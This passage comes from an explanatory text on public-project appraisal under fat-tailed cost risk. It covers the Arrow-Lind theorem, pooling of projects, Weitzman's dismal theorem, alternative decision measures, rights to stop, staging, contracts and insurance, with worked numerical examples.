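Adding futures within the same bounds makes the search for failure conditions more reliable, but it does not make up for bounds that are too narrow. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that sparse samples can weaken the statistical support for the conditions found. Kalra and colleagues, whose water model took five minutes per run, settled on 300 futures, which they judged enough to separate success from failure.

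A model's structure can also be wrong in ways that no input range covers. For climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) draws futures from several economic models without assigning a probability to each. A road's promoter could do the same with one traffic model in which a wider road attracts new drivers and another in which it does not. If the models favour different designs, the choice depends on whether widening attracts new drivers, a dependence that varying the traffic forecast by 20 or even 50 percent would not have revealed.

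## Decision rules when rare outcomes dominate the average

Minimax regret and info-gap analysis do not use probabilities, but most funders accept a project if its expected NPV, the probability-weighted average of its possible NPVs, is positive. A funder that makes many such decisions should come out ahead in total, because good and bad surprises roughly cancel.

The rule works only if the average is finite, analysts can estimate it, and whoever bears a loss can afford it. A power-law cost with an alpha of 1 or less has no finite average. A real project cannot cost more than its sponsor can raise, so its average cost is finite, but that average may depend on extremes that nobody has yet recorded.

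Ordinary practice can miss the average even when the tail is mild. The UK government defines an analyst's central estimate as the most likely value and says analysts may sometimes use the expected value instead. Under the earlier lognormal distribution of cost, the example project's NPV is 72 at the most likely cost and 13 at the average cost. The UK's adjustment for past forecast errors closes this gap only if the past projects include some extreme ones.

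### Spreading a loss over many taxpayers

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can ignore risk and consider only the average outcome. Their article, reprinted in *Risk and uncertainty* (Layard and Glaister, 2009), opens with the opposing view of the economist Jack Hirshleifer. He held that governments should discount for risk as private investors do, because otherwise they will crowd out private investments that earn more.

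Arrow and Lind's answer rests on how small each taxpayer's share is. People will pay roughly in proportion to the variance to avoid a small risk. If n taxpayers share a project equally, each bears 1/n of any surprise and 1/n² of the variance, so adding up over all of them gives

total cost of risk ≈ ½ × (R / income) × variance of the project / n

R is relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. With an R of 2, a pound is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved. If the example project's amounts are in millions of pounds, its cost has a standard deviation of £93 million, and each taxpayer earns £30,000, then the total cost of the risk is about £29 million if 10,000 people share it and £0.3 million if a million do.

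This reasoning supports the British practice of usually withholding contingency money from a project. The UK government says it "self-insures", so the responsible body uses the contingency figure to plan its reserves instead.

People often confuse spreading a risk among many people with pooling many projects. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, attributes the pooling argument to Arrow and Lind. But Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their conclusion that the result depends on distributing each risk among many people, not on pooling investments. If Arrow and Lind are right, a government that builds a single dam can ignore the risk, provided enough people share the cost.

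In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees gave a new proof and concluded that the theorem applies only in very limited circumstances. A project's returns must be unrelated to people's other income, which is unrealistic for infrastructure whose use rises and falls with the economy. Each person's share must also shrink as the population grows, which fails for an electricity grid that has to grow with the population. It also fails when the harm falls on a small group, such as the residents of a valley that a dam will flood. Taxes also link other people to a project's returns, because when the state taxes farmers' gains from an irrigation project, everyone else's tax bill or services change.

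Muskrat Falls did not meet two of these conditions. The $3.9 billion construction overrun came to about $7,800 for each of the province's half a million residents, compared with about $100 each if all Canadians had shared it. When the oil price fell, the province lost oil income and the dam lost its advantage over burning oil.

A fat tail weakens the argument even where the conditions hold. Foldes and Rees's proof assumes finite averages, and the formula above needs a finite variance. With an alpha of 1.3, the variance is infinite and the total cost of risk shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − alpha), where n is the number of taxpayers, provided the harm to any one taxpayer is limited. Increasing the number of taxpayers tenfold then only halves the total cost of risk, instead of cutting it to a tenth.

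Geddes writes in *Comment* that there is a stalemate in the wider debate over whether taxpayers or private investors bear project risk more cheaply. Arrow and Lind's conclusion is a good approximation for a routine road in a large country, but not for Muskrat Falls.

### Pooling a hundred projects

A funder with many projects can also rely on pooling, since savings on some projects offset overruns on others. If the errors are independent and have a finite variance, the scatter of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, so with 100 projects it is a tenth of its value for a single project.

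With an alpha between 1 and 2, a few projects dominate the total. The worst of N projects has an overrun of roughly the size that one project in N exceeds, which grows in proportion to N^(1/alpha). The total scatters by about as much as that one project, and dividing by N gives

scatter of the average ∝ N^(1/alpha − 1)

Scatter here means something like the width of the middle half of outcomes, because the standard deviation is infinite.

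| Tail exponent (alpha) | Reduction in scatter with 100 projects | Projects needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 10 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 1,000 |
| 1.3 | 2.9 times | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 times | 100 billion |

The estimated alpha for IT projects is 1.3, so a ministry with 100 of them gets less than a third of the protection it might expect from spreading risk across them. A reserve based on the ministry's own records will usually also be too small, because those records probably don't include the rarest disasters.

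Losses that occur together weaken pooling in a similar way, even without a fat tail. By the earlier formula for correlated cost items, a correlation of 0.1 between projects, for example from a national shortage of builders, limits the reduction from pooling 100 projects to 3 times. A funder that relies on pooling should therefore check for common causes as carefully as for fat tails.

### The dismal theorem

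Weitzman (2009) examined an extreme case of this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future. The answer depends on the value of that extra unit averaged across possible futures, and its value is very high in futures where people are very poor.

Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite. But if analysts have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, their forecast has wider tails, which follow a power law. The probability of a collapse falls slowly as the collapse gets deeper, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The average is therefore infinite, however many observations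 the analysts have. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

He then made the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Valuing a life at 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at 1 percent of today's consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts it at 0.1 percent. The answer depends heavily on this assumption.

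Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem requires both a very fat tail and a value of extra consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued consumption this way would spend almost everything it had to avert an asteroid strike, no matter how improbable. He also examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries and found a tail exponent of 4.2 for falls of more than 15 percent and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. He concluded that these tails were too thin for the theorem to apply.

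His margin is narrower than he thought, because the danger point is a risk aversion equal to his exponent, not one point above it. The extra point applies to exponents of the density, and he measured his on cumulative probabilities. Weitzman considers a risk aversion of 2 plausible, which is well below 4.2 but close to 2.4, an estimate with a standard error of 0.75.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) sorted the objections into three groups. The first was that an infinite value for one extra unit of sacrifice does not make the best total sacrifice infinite. Millner accepted this for a sacrifice that is certain to help the future, but showed that the problem can return when its effect is uncertain. He found the second group, the objections to fat tails, unconvincing. He agreed with the third group, which questioned the assumed value of consumption near zero,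 and showed that a different but reasonable assumption makes the answer finite. The dispute then becomes an ethical one about how bad a catastrophe is.

Little of this carries over to an ordinary project. Weitzman wrote that a fat tail matters much less when the risk affects only a small part of a society's assets, because exposure is then limited. But Nordhaus offers a useful test, in which he moves the cut-off for the rarest event in the analysis further out and checks whether the answer settles. In the next table, the example project always has a one-in-three chance of costing more than 156, and only the shape of the tail beyond that differs. Each row caps costs at the cut-off.

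| Cost that is exceeded by | Average NPV, lognormal | Alpha = 2 | Alpha = 1.3 | Alpha = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project in 10 | +23 | +19 | +1 | −19 |
| One in 100 | +14 | −0.5 | −53 | −137 |
| One in 1,000 | +13 | −7 | −84 | −255 |
| One in 10,000 | +13 | −9 | −103 | −373 |
| No cut-off | +13 | −9 | −129 | No average |

With the lognormal, the average NPV settles once the analyst includes the one-in-100 case. With an alpha of 2 it also settles, but only after the verdict has changed. With an alpha of 1, each further step lowers it by another 118. The last two columns are harsher than the IT data because they put a third of projects in the tail rather than a tenth. An analyst can run this test on any simulation, and should distrust an average NPV that is still changing at the last cut-off.

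### Other rules for the example project

A funder that distrusts the average can look at other figures. The table gives four for the same three tails.

| Measure | Lognormal | Alpha = 2 | Alpha = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NPV | +13 | −9 | −129 |
| P80 cost | 198 | 200 | 229 |
| Chance of losing more than 100 | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases | 262 | 644 | 2,721 |

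A P80 budget is a good way to decide how much money to set aside, but it doesn't show how large the overruns in the tail could be. The P80 is almost the same for the lognormal and for an alpha of 2, although the average NPV is positive under one and negative under the other. A sponsor that budgets 200 still needs a plan for the one project in five that costs more.

A ceiling on the loss suits a sponsor that a large loss could ruin. The sponsor names the largest loss it could survive, say 100, and the highest probability of exceeding it that it will accept. If it will accept 5 percent, it rejects the project in all three cases. The rule's weakness is that it treats a loss of 101 and a loss of 10,000 the same. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes a related objection to forecasts of a "collapse" or a "disaster". Under a fat tail no size of disaster is typical, so the probability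 of one is of little use unless the forecaster also gives its size.

The average loss in the worst 5 percent of outcomes takes the size of losses into account, and it rises tenfold from the mildest tail to the fattest. It is also the hardest measure to estimate. In a reference class of 355 railways, the worst 5 percent is 18 projects, and one extreme record among them can change the average substantially. With 20 past projects, the worst 5 percent is a single record. For alphas of 1 or less, the average has no finite value.

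Some economists prefer to subtract a penalty for risk from the average. In theory, the right penalty is the difference between the average and the certain sum people would accept in place of the uncertain outcome. The OECD notes that the information needed to calculate this is difficult or expensive to get. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is simpler, but when alpha is 2 or less the standard deviation is infinite, so the rule rejects every project with such a tail, however large its benefits.

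Governments that penalise risk usually do it through the discount rate. France uses 1.2 percent plus 2 percent times the project's beta, which is the percentage change in the project's net benefits when national consumption changes by 1 percent. At an average cost of 143, the example project has an NPV of 72 with a beta of 0, 27 with a beta of 1, and −5 with a beta of 2. Gollier estimates that ignoring beta reduces society's welfare by the equivalent of 15 to 45 percent of its consumption. The size of that estimate depends heavily on his model, but some loss is plausible because a single rate undervalues projects that pay off in bad times, such as flood barriers.

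The French penalty does not address cost overruns. A sponsor pays for construction at the start, so a higher discount rate lowers the present value of the benefits and leaves the cost unchanged. BTRE, an Australian government transport research bureau, also warned that raising the rate to allow for risk can distort the ranking of projects. From 1997 until 2012, Norway used rates of 3.5 to 8 percent according to each project's risk. An official report in 2012 recommended a single rate of 4 percent, partly because the room for judgement in choosing a rate let interested parties influence the result.

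### The right to stop

A sponsor can also change the project so that extreme outcomes affect it less. The cheapest change may be a real right to stop. Under British rules, analysts ignore money already spent, so a sponsor should continue only if the benefits exceed the remaining cost. Suppose the example project's sponsor learns the true final cost during construction and abandons the project if finishing would cost more than another 156.

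| When the sponsor learns the final cost | Average NPV, lognormal | Alpha = 2 | Alpha = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After spending 50 | +29 | +29 | +28 |
| After spending 100 | +23 | +22 | +18 |
| After spending 150 | +19 | +17 | +11 |
| Never, or it always finishes | +13 | −9 | −129 |

If the forecast is early and honest, the shape of the tail hardly matters, because the sponsor can stop before paying for the extreme cases. The right to stop is worth 16 if the tail is lognormal and 157 if alpha is 1.3, so it is worth most when the tail is fat, the case analysts know least about.

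Real sponsors get much less than this. Infrastructure Australia warns that abandoning a project during delivery can cost almost as much as finishing it. In the example, a cancellation bill of 50 has the same effect as learning the final cost only after spending another 50. Sponsors also seldom receive an honest forecast. Suppose the sponsor has spent 100 and hears that another 40 will finish the job. It continues, hears the same at 140 and again at 180, and ends up spending 300, although each decision was correct on the figures it had. A sponsor can prevent this by agreeing in advance on a spending level that triggers a new estimate from outsiders. An automatic stop at that level would be too crude, since it could cancel a project that needs only 10 more to deliver benefits worth 156.

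Having the right to stop is not enough either, since both Muskrat Falls and Yacyretá went ahead despite good chances to stop.

### Stages and small repeated units

Building in stages gives a sponsor a natural point to stop. Suppose the sponsor builds the smaller version for 50, with benefits of up to 6 a year, and decides three years later whether to expand it. Expansion costs 60 instead of the 50 it would have cost at the start.

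| Yearly benefits if capacity allows | NPV, full project at once | NPV, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −22 | 28 |
| 10 | 56 | 44 |
| 14 | 119 | 93 |
| Average | 51 | 55 |

The sponsor expands only if demand is high. Staging does worse in two of the three cases but better on average, and it remains better on average for expansion costs up to 73. The result can reverse if the three levels of demand are not equally likely. The UK government has this reservation about real options analysis, the general name for such calculations. The method usually requires probabilities for the scenarios, and guessed probabilities can make the result look more precise than it is.

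Lapeyre and Quinet (2017), in *A simple GDP-based model for public investments at risk*, found that official directives had never adopted such methods and that only a few studies had applied them to specific cases. That has since changed somewhat. Infrastructure Australia's 2021 guide includes a worked decision tree and suggests approving a whole programme but committing to it one project at a time.

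Small repeated units limit losses further, because each finished unit is useful by itself, unlike a half-built dam. Suppose the example project consists of 20 units that each cost 5 and bring benefits worth 7.8. If the first two cost 9 each, the sponsor can stop with a loss of 2.4 instead of completing all 20 at that price and losing 24.

The mild overruns of solar and wind farms fit this reasoning, although the earlier comparison of modular projects with others was too weak to show that dividing a project into units makes extreme overruns less likely. A low overrun also does not show that the repeated design was cheap to begin with. Twenty small units can cost more than one large plant, and a tunnel or bridge may have no small version.

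### Fixed-price contracts and insurance

A sponsor can pay someone else to take on the tail risk instead of avoiding it. The UK government advises transferring a risk only to an organisation that can manage it better, and only if the transfer is worth its cost.

A fixed-price contract protects the sponsor only up to the loss the contractor can absorb. Suppose a builder agrees to finish the example project for 150 and can lose 50 before going bankrupt. The builder covers the part of the cost between 150 and 200, which averages about 13 for all three tails. The sponsor still bears the part above 200, which averages 17 for the lognormal, 40 for an alpha of 2 and 159 for an alpha of 1.3.

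The powerhouse contract at Muskrat Falls cost far more in the end than the lowest bids, so a bid may not be the final price. One contract is not enough evidence of what such agreements usually achieve.

Insurance has a similar limit. If an insurer agreed to pay all costs above 256, the average claim would be 9 for the lognormal, 31 for an alpha of 2 and 147 for an alpha of 1.3. An insurer that doesn't know the tail has to set its price for the worst of these cases, cap its payments or refuse cover. *Concluding remarks*, a text on Arrow and Lind's theorem, adds that some insurance markets don't exist. Others suffer because the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy, or because insured customers take less care.

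Even at a fair price, insurance does not raise the average NPV, because the premium equals the average claim. With an alpha of 2, the example project still loses 9 on average with insurance. Insurance therefore makes sense for a small city that could not survive a cost of 400, but it cannot turn a bad project into a good one. The right to stop the project can, because it avoids the spending instead of transferring the cost to an insurer.
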